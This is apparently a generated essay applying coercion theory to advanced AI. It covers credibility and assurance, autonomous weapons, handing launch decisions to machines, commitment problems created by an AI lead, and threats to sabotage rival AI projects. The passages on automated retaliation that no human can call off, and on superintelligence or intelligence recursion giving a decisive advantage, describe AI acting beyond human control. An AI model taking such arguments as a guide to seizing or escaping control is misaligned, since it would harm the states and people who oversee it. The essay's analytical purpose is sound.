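# Advanced AI as an instrument of coercion between states short of war

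## What coercion between states is and how it works

Coercion is the attempt to get another state to act, or not to act, by threatening harm that it can avoid by complying. It is an ordinary part of foreign policy and often involves no fighting between the two sides. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020), an introduction for military officers, gives the example of President Eisenhower, who in 1956 used economic and diplomatic threats to make Britain, France and Israel halt their operations against Egypt. More recently President Trump threatened Mexico with economic sanctions to make it hold back migrants heading for the United States.

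Artificial intelligence (AI) matters to coercion because it may help a state break into a rival's computer networks, fabricate compromising material about its officials, and send messages to large numbers of its citizens in their own language. Making harm easier does not necessarily make threats more effective, and whether AI does both depends on what makes a threat work.

### Force, persuasion and the power to hurt

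The modern theory of coercion owes most to the American economist Thomas Schelling and his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Its first chapter, "The Diplomacy of Violence", distinguishes taking something by brute force from making an opponent hand it over. Brute force depends only on being stronger than the opponent, but making the opponent hand something over depends on what they value and fear, because they have to decide. A tank can cross a junction whatever the other drivers want, while someone who pushes in with an ordinary car relies on the others to care about their own cars.

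A coercer therefore wants to keep the harm in reserve. A kidnapper who kills the hostage has nothing left to trade. The target must also expect the harm and be able to escape it by complying. A threat to kill someone whatever he does, in Schelling's words, "gives him no choice". Persuasion, by contrast, tries to change what the other side believes or wants, without threatening harm if it fails.

War and coercion overlap, since the same bombing may serve to destroy a country's army or to make its leaders give up. Hurting a population coerces its government only if the people who make the decisions feel the pain too. Schelling's example is London in 1940. The raids might have frightened Londoners into fleeing, but Churchill was not going to change policy for fear of a few casualties, and the bombs mattered to him mainly because they delayed trains and interrupted work.

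Resolve, meaning how much a state will sacrifice to get its way, is therefore important. Biddle argues that resolve usually matters more than raw power in these contests. When the United States tried to coerce North Vietnam in the 1960s, North Vietnam eventually coerced it instead, by making victory require more sacrifice than Americans would accept.

### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence is coercion that demands the target not do something, while compellence demands that the target do something or undo what it has done. Schelling coined the word "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment* and explained the difference with two cars. A driver who parks across the road deters, because he can sit still and leave any oncoming driver to choose whether to crash. A driver who wants him to move has a harder job, because she must go so fast that she can no longer stop, yet leave him time to get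 out of the way.

Compellence is difficult for several reasons. The compeller has to move first, and often has to start the punishment and keep it up until the target acts, so the punishment must be one the compeller can also endure. It has to set a deadline, or the target can delay forever, and the deadline has to leave enough time to comply. The demand is also vaguer than in deterrence, because "go back" doesn't specify how far, whereas "stop where you are" is clear. Finally, a state that tells its rival to retreat a mile cannot show in advance that it won't demand a second mile, unless it has a long record of keeping such promises, whereas a deterring state shows every day that it spares those who stay behind the line. Compellence succeeds only about 35 percent of the time, according to studies that Biddle cites.

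Compellence sometimes works with little effort or risk. In June 1945 French troops held the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, which France meant to annex, and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it left the valley. The French depended entirely on those supplies, and Schelling reports that the message worked. The pressure built up slowly, gave France no occasion to shoot, and would clearly end when the troops withdrew.

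The line between deterrence and compellence is less sharp than their definitions suggest. President Kennedy's warnings in 1962 against placing missiles in Cuba were deterrence, but once the missiles were there he had to compel their removal. His naval quarantine regained some of the deterrer's advantage of being able to wait, because it left the Soviet government about forty-eight hours to decide whether its ships should seek a collision. Schelling also points out that a threat meant to stop something already under way, such as subversion or electronic disturbance, has the awkward timing of compellence even when the state making the threat sees itself as the defender. A government faces this problem when it wants a rival to end an influence campaign or get out of the computers that run its power grid.

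### Punishment and denial

A coercer can threaten punishment, which means hurting the target, or denial, which means making the target's plan fail. NATO relied on both during the Cold War, telling Moscow in effect that an invasion of Western Europe would fail and that, if it succeeded, the Soviet Union would suffer for it.

The best-known test of punishment against denial is *Bombing to Win* (1996), by the political scientist Robert Pape. It examines the use of air power to coerce and concludes that it worked by attacking the enemy's military strategy, not its economy, people or leaders. Pape later recalled that he had studied 40 cases, from the First World War to the Gulf War of 1991. These were wars, so the result may not hold in peacetime. But it is not encouraging for coercion short of war, where there is often no campaign to defeat and the coercer has little except punishment to threaten.

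Alexander George, another founder of the field, studied how coercers deliver threats. The strongest form is the ultimatum, which combines a demand, a time limit, and a threat that is believable and painful enough to make the target comply. Weaker forms omit the time limit, try one measure and wait, or gradually increase the pressure. George called the whole practice coercive diplomacy, and he included rewards for complying.

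### When a target gives in

What does the target weigh? Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls its decision a "concession gamble". The target considers what it would have to give up, how likely the coercer is to carry out the threat, how bad that would be, and how likely it is to suffer anyway after giving in. One can write this as a rule. Let C be the cost of giving in, H the harm threatened, p the chance of suffering that harm after refusing, and q the chance of suffering it after complying. Refusing then costs p × H on average. Complying costs C for certain and a further q × H on average. The target does better to yield when C + q × H is less than p × H, which is the same as

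C < (p − q) × H

Credibility, p in the rule, is how likely the target thinks the coercer is to carry out the threat if the target refuses. Assurance is the target's confidence that the coercer will spare it if it complies, so greater assurance means a lower q.

Suppose that the target would lose 10 by giving in, the threatened harm is 100, and the target sees a 0.3 chance that the coercer will act if it refuses. If it sees only a 0.05 chance of suffering the harm after complying, the right-hand side is 0.25 × 100, or 25, which is more than 10, so the target yields. If it puts that chance at 0.25 instead, the right-hand side drops to 5 and the target refuses, even though the coercer is as strong and the threat as credible as before. Doubling the harm to 200 would only make the two sides equal, at 10 each. If the two probabilities are equal, no threatened harm is large enough to make the target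 yield, because complying does not reduce its chance of suffering that harm.

Iraq in the 1990s came close to this last case. Saddam Hussein destroyed his weapons programmes under pressure and admitted inspectors, but came to believe that the sanctions would stay whatever he did. Pauly quotes him telling his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he chose to do without the inspectors.

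The rule also distinguishes an assurance, which lowers q, from a reward, which lowers C. Kennedy offered both in 1962 when he pledged not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Pauly argues in the closing chapter of his book, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, that the pledge mattered more and that Khrushchev would have settled for it alone, though he concedes this is a minority view.

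An experiment supports treating p and q separately. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro gave 1,028 Americans a fictional crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu (Senkaku) Islands, which Japan administers. Some respondents read that China had kept to an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam, and others that it had broken the deal and pressed Vietnam for more. The first group trusted China's assurances more and was about 13 percent less willing to resist, though both groups found its threat equally credible. Officials might reason differently from the ordinary citizens surveyed, but Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro expect officials to think further ahead than the public and so to worry about q at least as much.

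Coercers seem to focus mostly on p. They send costly signals, which are acts that a state without resolve would not find worth doing, or they make it hard for themselves to back down. Pauly counted the threats and assurances in American National Security Strategy documents since 1987 and found, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances. A coercer also sets C by choosing how much to demand. Sechser notes in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* that larger demands carry a greater risk of war.

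The rule simplifies by treating the harm as the same size after refusal and after compliance, though a target that complies often fears a new demand. It also leaves out pride and the wish to look tough to other states, unless one counts these as part of C. All the quantities are the target's own estimates, which the coercer can only guess at. American officials who thought they were asking North Vietnam for something limited misjudged C.

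### Blackmail and influence operations

Blackmail means demanding a concession under threat of releasing or using damaging material, whether true or fabricated. The rule applies to it unchanged. Its weak point is q, because the blackmailer can keep a copy of the material and make new demands. Schelling remarked in passing that ordinary blackmailers have trouble giving assurances when they want their victims to do something.

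Ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, has the same problem. In May 2017, criminals linked to North Korea released the WannaCry virus, which hit 230,000 computers in 150 countries and demanded 300 to 600 dollars from each victim. Pauly reports that about 300 had paid after a week. The victims had no reason to think that paying would bring their files back, and the hackers did little to restore them. Distrust does not explain every refusal, since some victims surely had backups or did not much need the files. But almost nobody paid, even though the harm had already happened and p was therefore as high as it could be.

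An influence operation is a covert, coordinated effort by or for a state to shape opinion or decisions in another. It usually isn't coercion. If agents of one state secretly convince another country's voters that an alliance is a waste of money, they have made no demand and offered no way to avoid harm. The target government may not even know about the operation, and it has no p and q to compare. The operation becomes coercive when it carries a threat, as when the sponsor lets the government know that the campaign will continue until it drops a policy. It also becomes coercive when it supports a threat made elsewhere. For instance, it might convince the public that a threatened blockade is certain to come and would be unbearable, which raises p and H in the minds of people the government has to listen to.

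HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, includes persistent meddling in elections among its examples of interstate coercion. Yet its own definition requires demands for the target to comply with, and secret meddling comes with none. The distinction between coercion and secret influence matters in practice because an influence operation generally works better if nobody knows who is behind it, whereas a threat works only if the target knows who is making it and what they want.

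### AI and the evidence about it

Two kinds of AI system matter most here. A large language model is trained on text and can write, reason, converse and produce computer code. An AI agent uses software tools to carry out tasks of many steps by itself, and most current agents have a language model at their core. Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) follows the political scientist Michael Horowitz in comparing AI to electricity more than to nuclear weapons, because it works through other capabilities. A state is therefore more likely to threaten another with a cyberattack, a leak or an embargo than with AI itself, and AI may alter any of the four terms in the rule. Lonergan expects AI to strengthen threats in some ways and weaken them in others, since a threat that a machine will carry out may be easier to believe and harder to call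 off.

Each kind of evidence on AI coercion has limits. Theorists can work out which way a change in p or q should push a target, but not how far. The historical record covers real governments with real stakes, but nearly all of it predates advanced AI. It is also a skewed sample. Pauly points out that the states that pursue nuclear weapons knowing the risks are the most determined ones, so the recorded threats were made against the hardest targets. Survey experiments can isolate a single cause, but their respondents have nothing to lose. Trials of AI persuasion measure shifts in individual opinion, not changes in government policy. Researchers also simulate crises with AI models playing the leaders, but ministers may not behave as the models do. Tests of AI in cyberattack establish what a system can break into, but not whether anyone would concede under the threat of it. Investigators who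 document real operations and cases of blackmail can describe only those that came to light, and a government that quietly gave in has good reason to keep that secret.

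## Theory: how AI changes the credibility of threats

The target of a threat has good reason to doubt it, because a state that would never fight gains as much as a determined one if its rival gives in, and so has an incentive to make the same threats. Words alone are weak evidence of resolve. The target learns more from costly signals, and AI may change both how costly these are and what the target can infer from them.

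### Sinking costs and tying hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a state can show resolve. A state sinks costs when it spends money it cannot recover whatever happens next, for example by moving troops. It ties its hands when it does something that does it little harm now but will hurt it badly if it backs down. For example, voters may punish a president who promises on television to defend an ally and then does nothing. Fearon called this punishment audience costs. In the model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying hands. But tying hands also raises the risk of war, because a leader who cannot easily retreat may have to fight a rival who also stands firm.

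Few real acts show resolve only through their upfront cost or only by making it harder to back down. A tripwire force, a contingent too small to stop an invasion, costs money to keep abroad, and the deaths of its soldiers would make it very hard for its government to stay out of the war. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, makes a similar point about mobilisation, which a state pays for whether or not it fights and which also improves its chance of winning. When he put both effects into one model, bluffing became possible again.

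### Cheap force

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human directing each step. They promise to make war less deadly for the attacker and less expensive, as remotely piloted drones already do. Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, note that the United States carried out 568 drone strikes between 2002 and 2015 without a pilot casualty. A state's threat is easier to believe when carrying it out puts few of its own people at risk and takes little money. The political scientist Amy Zegart (2014) had already made this argument about armed drones, suggesting that cheap signals might come to coerce better than costly ones. In later remarks quoted in Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, she said that armed drones let a state carry out threats at "vanishingly low costs" against a target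 without them.

AI also makes the deployment that backs up a threat cheaper, which can make it less convincing. Suppose a state wants a rival to give up a disputed island, and the rival cannot tell how much the state wants it. The island is worth 10 to a resolved state and 4 to an unresolved one. Sending a force to the area costs 6, and the rival will give in if the deployment convinces it. The resolved state gains 10 − 6 = 4 by deploying. The unresolved state would lose 2, so it stays at home, and the rival can take a deployment as proof of resolve. Now suppose AI cuts the cost to 3 by replacing crews with machines. The resolved state would gain 7 and the unresolved state 1. Both would deploy if that made the rival give in, so the rival learns nothing about resolve from seeing a deployment. A deployment distinguishes the two states only if it costs more than 4 and less than 10.

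A threat backed by a low-cost deployment can still be credible if AI also lowers the cost of war, which the example has so far left out. Sterbenz and Trager count a state as resolved if its chance of winning, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds the cost of fighting. Suppose the chance of winning is 0.8 and the cost of fighting is 4. Fighting is then worth 8 − 4 = 4 to the state that values the island at 10, but 3.2 − 4 = −0.8 to the state that values it at 4, so the second state's threat is a bluff. If AI halves the cost of fighting to 2, the second state gains 1.2 by fighting and would go to war. The low-cost deployment still fails to separate the two states, but the rival no longer needs it to, because both would carry out the threat. The remaining bluffers are states that want the island even less. A state that values it at 2 would lose by fighting, and it wouldn't bluff if the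 deployment cost 3, because that is more than the island is worth to it.

For the state that values the island at 4, the possibilities are:

| | Deployment costs | Fighting costs | Would it deploy? | Would it fight if refused? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 6 | 4 | No | No |
| AI cheapens only the deployment | 3 | 4 | Yes | No |
| AI cheapens the deployment and the war | 3 | 2 | Yes | Yes |

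Whether AI makes a threat more believable therefore depends on who is threatening whom. Sterbenz and Trager argue that both costs fall for a strong state facing a weak one, because the weak state can do little damage and machines can keep doing the fighting. Between near-equals, most of the cost of war comes from enemy attacks on a state's own cities and industry, and no foreseeable defence will stop them all. Sending robots towards a nuclear power shows very little willingness to suffer a nuclear attack. Sterbenz and Trager expect near-equals to keep using tripwires, and they expect willingness to risk soldiers to matter more as fewer soldiers are needed. In *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a report by a Harvard study group, Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) claim that autonomous weapons generally strengthen threats without large mobilisations. By Sterbenz and Trager's reasoning, this is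 true against weak targets but not strong ones.

If using machines makes a deployment less expensive, and so a weaker signal of resolve, a state could send twice as many to bring the expense back up. In principle any expense would work as a signal, even burning money. Sterbenz and Trager answer that no leader has ever been willing to burn money, and that leaders look for the cheapest signal that will work. Their answer seems inadequate, because a large robot fleet also helps to win and so isn't pure waste. The harder problem is that most of the expense comes earlier, when the state builds the fleet. That spending shows a general intention to remain a great power, but is little evidence that the state would fight over a particular island. The rival also has to know how much the machines cost, which is hard to judge from a satellite photograph when they consist largely of software.

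A low-cost deployment can also make a threat more credible without revealing anything about the deploying state. Suppose half the original fighting cost of 4 goes on getting forces into place. Once they are there, the state that values the island at 4 compares an expected gain of 3.2 with a remaining cost of 2, so it would now fight and its threat is no longer a bluff. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation that models two major powers confronting each other over a third country, reaches the compatible result that cheaper mobilisation would make American commitments more credible. It also finds that cheaper fighting would make America's competitors somewhat readier to use force.

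Overwhelming power may also make a state's threats less convincing. A demand is credible partly because it carries risks for the state making it, and a very powerful state risks little. Sechser named this problem Goliath's curse. Sterbenz and Trager expect such states to rely on their reputation for keeping their word, which makes war more likely because both sides may fight rather than look weak. They also expect strong states to make threats over matters that previously weren't worth the trouble. A target that a rival can strike at so little risk may also lack assurance that complying will make it safe.

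### Handing the decision to a machine

In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev warned Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador to Moscow, that any tanks the United States sent to hold Berlin would burn. "Our rockets will fly automatically," he said. Schelling used the story to discuss threats that would ruin the state that carried them out. Such a threat is hard to believe because the state that makes it can choose again later. It could remove the doubt by giving up that choice, as a commander does by burning the bridge behind his troops. If a government had to carry out its threat and its rival knew this, it would probably never need to. But Schelling added that it is "hard to make it believed" that a government has no choice, because the Soviets would expect the Americans to think again and find a way to give them one more chance.

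AI seems to let states make threats more credible by removing the human decision to carry them out. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) compares a nuclear crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it go. Governments have tried weaker versions, such as letting junior officers launch or keeping missiles on hair-trigger alert, but a person must still decide to launch. A computer would launch even when doing so was irrational, unless someone had programmed it not to. The paper's experiment with British politicians and citizens gives the argument some support, though the politicians did not find the automated threat more believable.

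Delegation ties a state's hands only if the rival can see it and the state cannot undo it. Schelling (1980) set out the same conditions for human negotiators in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A negotiator gains from instructions that are difficult or impossible to change, provided the other side can see this. A burnt bridge meets both conditions, since the enemy can watch it burn and nobody can rebuild it quickly. Software meets neither very well. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) concede in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a state would be unlikely to share the source code of its launch system, because the enemy might find a weakness in it. A state that would gain from being believed also has a motive to claim a system it never built. Even a state that published its code would have to show that the system was running that code and that nobody could switch it off.

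One can put this in symbols. Let p₀ be the chance, in the target's eyes, that the leader would carry out the threat by choice. Let a be the chance that the machine exists and is on, and b the chance that the leader could still step in and take back the decision. The credibility of the threat is then

p = p₀ + a × (1 − b) × (1 − p₀)

Delegation raises p above p₀ only if a is above 0 and b is below 1. If a is 0, the target is sure that the story is false, and if b is 1, the leader can always intervene and so is in the same position as one with no machine.

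Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a does not have to be large, and the formula supports them. If p₀ is 0.05, a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, credibility rises from 0.05 to 0.145. If the harm is 1,000 and giving in means a loss of 100, the expected harm from refusing rises from 50 to 145, which is enough to make a target yield if it trusts that compliance will spare it. They also list ways to raise a. The state could test the system in view of others, its leader could publicly stake his reputation on it, or the target's own spies might confirm it. A leader who is losing a war, or who distrusts his generals, might seem capable of using such a system.

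Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a target may back down because it worries about a malfunction. But a machine that might launch by mistake is dangerous whether or not the target gives in, so this fear gives the target a reason to comply only if the coercer promises to switch the machine off afterwards. The coercer therefore needs a machine that it can switch off once the target complies but not before, and it has to convince the target of both. If each side has such a machine, both could become bound to incompatible positions, as in Schelling's example of two people who bargain by letter and each sign a binding final offer before the other's arrives.

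Governments seem wary of binding themselves to carry out threats. Reiter's *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (2025) disputes the view, shared by Schelling and Fearon, that states often tie their hands. It argues that leaders fear being dragged into the wrong war, so they keep a way out and prefer to show resolve by sinking costs. The usual counterexample is the Soviet Perimeter system, known in the West as Dead Hand. It watched for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, and if it lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker, who still had to decide whether to fire. Reiter's *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls* (2025) concludes that no state has given a computer the power to start a war by itself. Reiter allows that leaders might tie their hands in narrow circumstances, which could include facing defeat.

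### Capabilities that work only while secret

Some of the most useful capabilities AI might give a state are ways into a rival's systems, but revealing these can make them useless. A new tank still works after the enemy has seen it, whereas a method of disabling missiles through a software flaw may not, because the enemy can repair the flaw. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) takes its title from *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine to deter attack but tells no one about it. A state with a secret capability can stay silent and deter nobody, make a claim that the rival may not believe, or prove the claim, which makes the threat more credible but risks losing the capability and with it some of the harm the state can threaten.

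American submarine tracking shows the risk of revealing a capability. In the 1960s the United States was very good at following Soviet missile submarines and kept quiet about it. After a spy ring told the Soviets, the United States took years to recover some of the ability it lost. But secrecy also makes it harder for a government to use a capability for coercion, because officials cannot build a threat around a weapon they do not know about. Green and Long describe classified war games in which many players are not allowed to know what a secret weapon does.

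Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* finds that states are more likely to reveal a secret military capability if they could replace it and if the rival is unlikely to find a countermeasure quickly. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence communications. It had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air-defence bureaucracy was slow to change. The United States kept hidden an early-1980s programme for interfering with Soviet military command, CANOPY WING, which East German sources described. That capability was hard to replace and apparently easy to counter.

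Under these conditions, AI could make threats more or less credible. A state whose AI finds new flaws faster than rivals can repair them could use one up as a demonstration, since it could expect to find another. The rival, having seen one, could suspect that there are more. But if the rival uses AI to repair its systems quickly, each demonstration achieves less, and the state has more reason to keep the flaws it finds secret. It is not clear from this reasoning which side will be faster.

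A state can also reveal what a capability does while hiding how it works. Green and Long report that in the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false information about how. As late as 1988 the CIA had seen no Soviet system able to counter stealth. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* treats the choice of what to reveal, and when, as an instrument of long-term competition, and its cases include the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft. Hiding the method is probably harder when a capability relies on a software flaw, because the victim of a demonstration can examine its own machines afterwards.

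### Opaque machines and accidents

An act can show resolve only if the target believes somebody meant it. In 1962 President Kennedy knew there were missiles in Cuba, but he most needed to know how far the Soviets would go. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions*, an essay on signalling and automation, argues that AI makes such questions harder to answer. If an autonomous aircraft crosses a border, a government may have ordered it or the software may have made a mistake, and it is harder to tell who was responsible when the system is more complex.

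If drones sometimes stray across a border by accident, an incursion is weaker evidence of a rival's resolve. Suppose the target thinks a rival is as likely to be resolved as not, and that in a crisis a resolved rival would deliberately send a drone across the border 80 percent of the time and an unresolved one 10 percent of the time. If drones never stray, an incursion makes the target 89 percent sure that the rival is resolved. If drones also stray in 30 percent of the cases in which nobody sends them, incursions occur 86 percent of the time with a resolved rival and 37 percent of the time with an unresolved one, so an incursion makes the target only 70 percent sure.

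Ambiguity can help a government back down by letting it blame the machine, but the excuse may not work. The Just Security essay cites research in which national security experts were less forgiving of an accident caused by an AI-directed system than of one caused by a person, mainly because they wanted to punish the rival for delegating lethal decisions.

Speed can undermine coercion because the target needs time to decide whether to comply. Sterbenz and Trager point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs sent American share prices plunging before people could intervene. Weapons that react to one another that fast might leave no time for a threat to work. But Sterbenz and Trager also suggest that machines might make fewer mistakes than people because they do not tire or panic.

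Others expect AI to make signals clearer. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that algorithms which combine data from many sensors reduce uncertainty about what a rival is doing, and so support deterrence. In the drone example, if the target's sensors could recognise two out of three stray flights as strays, an unexplained incursion would make the target 81 percent sure instead of 70. Better observation would also help with sunk costs, which impress only a target that notices them. But sensors observe forces and movements, and cannot directly measure how much a leader wants an island.

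In 2023, CSIS tested part of its argument with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. They managed a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers, and only one group received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities. The two groups chose similar responses, with no statistically significant difference. This is weak evidence that AI does not harm signalling, because a test with 29 players could detect only a large difference, and the groups differed in what they knew about the rival's AI, not in whether machines made any decisions. The players' comments were perhaps more useful. They wanted to send more reconnaissance aircraft to the area but worried that the rival's automated warning system would mistake this for preparation to attack. Some thought the danger was small because a system trained on the past would treat war as rare. But such a system might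 also underestimate a warning that its rival meant seriously.

### How far deduction goes

Deductive arguments like these can show that a target learns nothing about a state's resolve from a deployment that a bluffer could make just as easily, whatever the technology. They can also show that we cannot conclude that AI makes threats more believable by making force cheaper without knowing whether the cost of war falls as well.

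Game theory cannot supply the quantities. The values of 10 and 4 are invented, and nobody can measure what a real territory is worth to a particular leader. Game theory also cannot show which model applies. Leaders never bluff in Fearon's model but sometimes do in Slantchev's, because Slantchev assumes that mobilising also improves the odds of victory. Whether mobilising a drone fleet does so is an empirical question.

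The models also assume that people read signals sensibly. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) reports experiments in which low-cost signals, whether sunk-cost or hand-tying, were no more convincing than free ones, while high-cost signals were much more convincing. The only low-cost signal that helped was one where the state has already paid but can recover some of the cost by carrying out its threat. If officials react the same way, a modest robot deployment might fail to convince them even where the models predict success.

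Leaders may refuse to use a tactic even when a formal model shows it is their best option. In Fearon's model, leaders do best by tying their hands, which means making it harder for themselves to back down, but Reiter finds that leaders have mostly avoided this. If Reiter is right about Perimeter, the Soviet nuclear retaliation system, no government has yet handed a machine the decision to start a war, so the theory of delegated threats does not yet describe any real case.

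## Theory: promises, restraint and shifts in power

A coercer can make its threat more credible and still lose leverage if whatever strengthens the threat also weakens its promise to spare a target that complies. A large lead in AI could have this effect. In the earlier example, the target yielded because it saw a 0.3 chance of harm if it refused and only a 0.05 chance if it complied. If AI lets the coercer attack easily and with little warning, the chance of harm after refusal may double to 0.6. But an easy attack is also tempting after the target has complied, since the coercer could use it to enforce a new demand. If the chance of harm after compliance rises to 0.55, the right-hand side of the rule falls from 25 to 5. That is less than the 10 the target would lose by giving in, so it refuses.

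The coercer wants to promise that it will stop at its first demand, but the target has to judge whether the coercer will keep that promise once it is stronger.

### The commitment problem

A commitment problem arises when two states would both gain from a bargain but one of them will later have reason to break it. Fearon and another political scientist, Robert Powell, showed that such problems can cause war even if neither side is mistaken about the other's strength or aims. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adapts Fearon's and Powell's models to AI.

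Suppose states A and B are dividing something worth 1, such as influence over a region. If they fought now, each would have a 0.5 chance of winning and bear a cost of 0.1. A state's expected payoff from war is its chance of winning minus this cost. A expects to gain an AI lead that would raise its chance of winning to 0.8.

| | A's chance of winning | A's value of war | B's value of war | Shares for B that both prefer to war |
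|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| After A gains its AI lead | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

Once A has its lead, it can get 0.7 by fighting, so it will leave B at most 0.3. B can get 0.4 by fighting now, so it has reason to fight before A gains that lead, although the war would destroy 0.2 that the two could have shared.

A would like to avoid this by promising B a permanent share of 0.45. That would leave A with 0.55, more than the 0.4 it can expect from war today. But after gaining its lead, A could take 0.7 by fighting, or as much as 0.9 by threatening to fight, since B would get only 0.1 from a war. B can foresee this, so the promise does not reassure it. A could offer B a larger share in the meantime to make up for the smaller one later, but that helps only if the lead is still some way off.

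B is sure to do better by fighting early if A's chance of winning will rise by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Here the rise is 0.3 and the combined costs are 0.2. If the rise were smaller than the combined costs, waiting might be as good for B, depending on how hard A bargained. If AI also cut the cost of war to 0.05 for each side, a rise of just over 0.1 would be enough. Lower costs of war can make a threat more believable, but they also make a shift in power more dangerous.

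### Would an AI lead be decisive?

Some writers expect AI to shift power much further than this. Patell and Guest use "decisive strategic advantage" to mean the ability to get one's way in every field of power and to keep that ability indefinitely. Arguments that AI could provide this advantage usually involve superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a state with sole access to such AI could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even escape nuclear retaliation. They think the most likely route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months could then become too large to close.

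Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that any country would get so far ahead. They describe China as about six months behind the United States in the years up to 2025, and note that a rival could steal a finished model instead of building its own.

Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that even a very large lead in AI might not overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. To escape retaliation, a state would have to destroy all its rival's weapons at once or intercept all of them. A disarming strike would need thousands of steps to go right, and nobody could rehearse it, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate its chances of success. The rival could meanwhile add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or smuggle small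 bombs into the other country. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet can deter invasion. The United States has a far larger arsenal but has not been able to make the Kim regime stop developing nuclear weapons.

Nuclear weapons change the example by increasing the losses from war. If each side's losses were 0.5, they would total 1, and A's chance of winning could not rise by more than that, so B would have nothing to gain from fighting early. An AI lead is therefore decisive against a nuclear power only if it also removes that power's ability to retaliate.

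Fearon's argument applies only to states with well-hidden nuclear weapons. A state without them would face the full shift in power, and he accepts that the first state to exploit advanced AI might seize marginal territory even from a nuclear power. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection, points out that decisions to attack depend on what leaders believe about AI, so a government might go to war over a capability that its rival will never have. He adds that China may not want to attack if it expects to copy American advances and make better use of them.

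A government's confidence in its nuclear arsenal may also affect how it uses AI. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes strategic stability as neither side feeling pressed to strike first, so that any war would be deliberate. He argues that the surer a state is that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike and retaliate, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that could let a crisis escalate at machine speed. North Korea, or even Pakistan, might find automation more tempting than the United States would. AI could weaken this confidence by helping rivals track mobile missile launchers and submarines, though Horowitz notes that a launcher may have moved before a missile reaches it. He expects the danger to be greatest early on, when users trust a new system more than it deserves.

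Horowitz writes about AI built for particular military tasks, not superintelligence, and says there is too little evidence to test his argument. If he is right, a coercer that advertises its ability to find a rival's missiles may make its threats more frightening but also push the rival towards a less safe nuclear posture.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

A state that fears a rival's AI lead can try to prevent that lead without going to war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states openly threaten to disable any rival's bid for AI dominance. It calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. A state making such a bid would expect attacks on its project, which might begin with covert sabotage and escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and, finally,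 wider hostilities. In the example, B would hold A's chance of winning at 0.5 without having to fight.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe their strategy of threatening to sabotage rivals' AI projects as deterrence, but much of it is closer to compellence. American companies say they are already trying to build superhuman AI, so a rival threatening sabotage would be demanding that they stop work under way. The strategy also treats the threat as leverage to make rivals accept inspections, which is a demand to do something new.

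Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND object that a state loses about as much by halting its AI project as by having it sabotaged. In the rule for when a target yields, C is then about equal to H, so the target would be nearly indifferent even if the threat were certain to be carried out and the assurance were perfect.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even if it did not stop a determined rival. It would force the rival to spend money on protection, steer it away from the riskiest kinds of research, and expose its intentions if it carried on. The second argument is the most persuasive, because a rival that gives up only fully automated AI research loses less than its whole programme, which brings C below H. The alternative is to raise H by threatening things other than AI projects, but *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in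 California, warns that this would be much more likely to escalate.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly. The sample of games is small, but it suggests a problem with assurance too. If states routinely sabotage each other, a target that complies cannot expect the sabotage to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is part of a cyber command's ordinary work.

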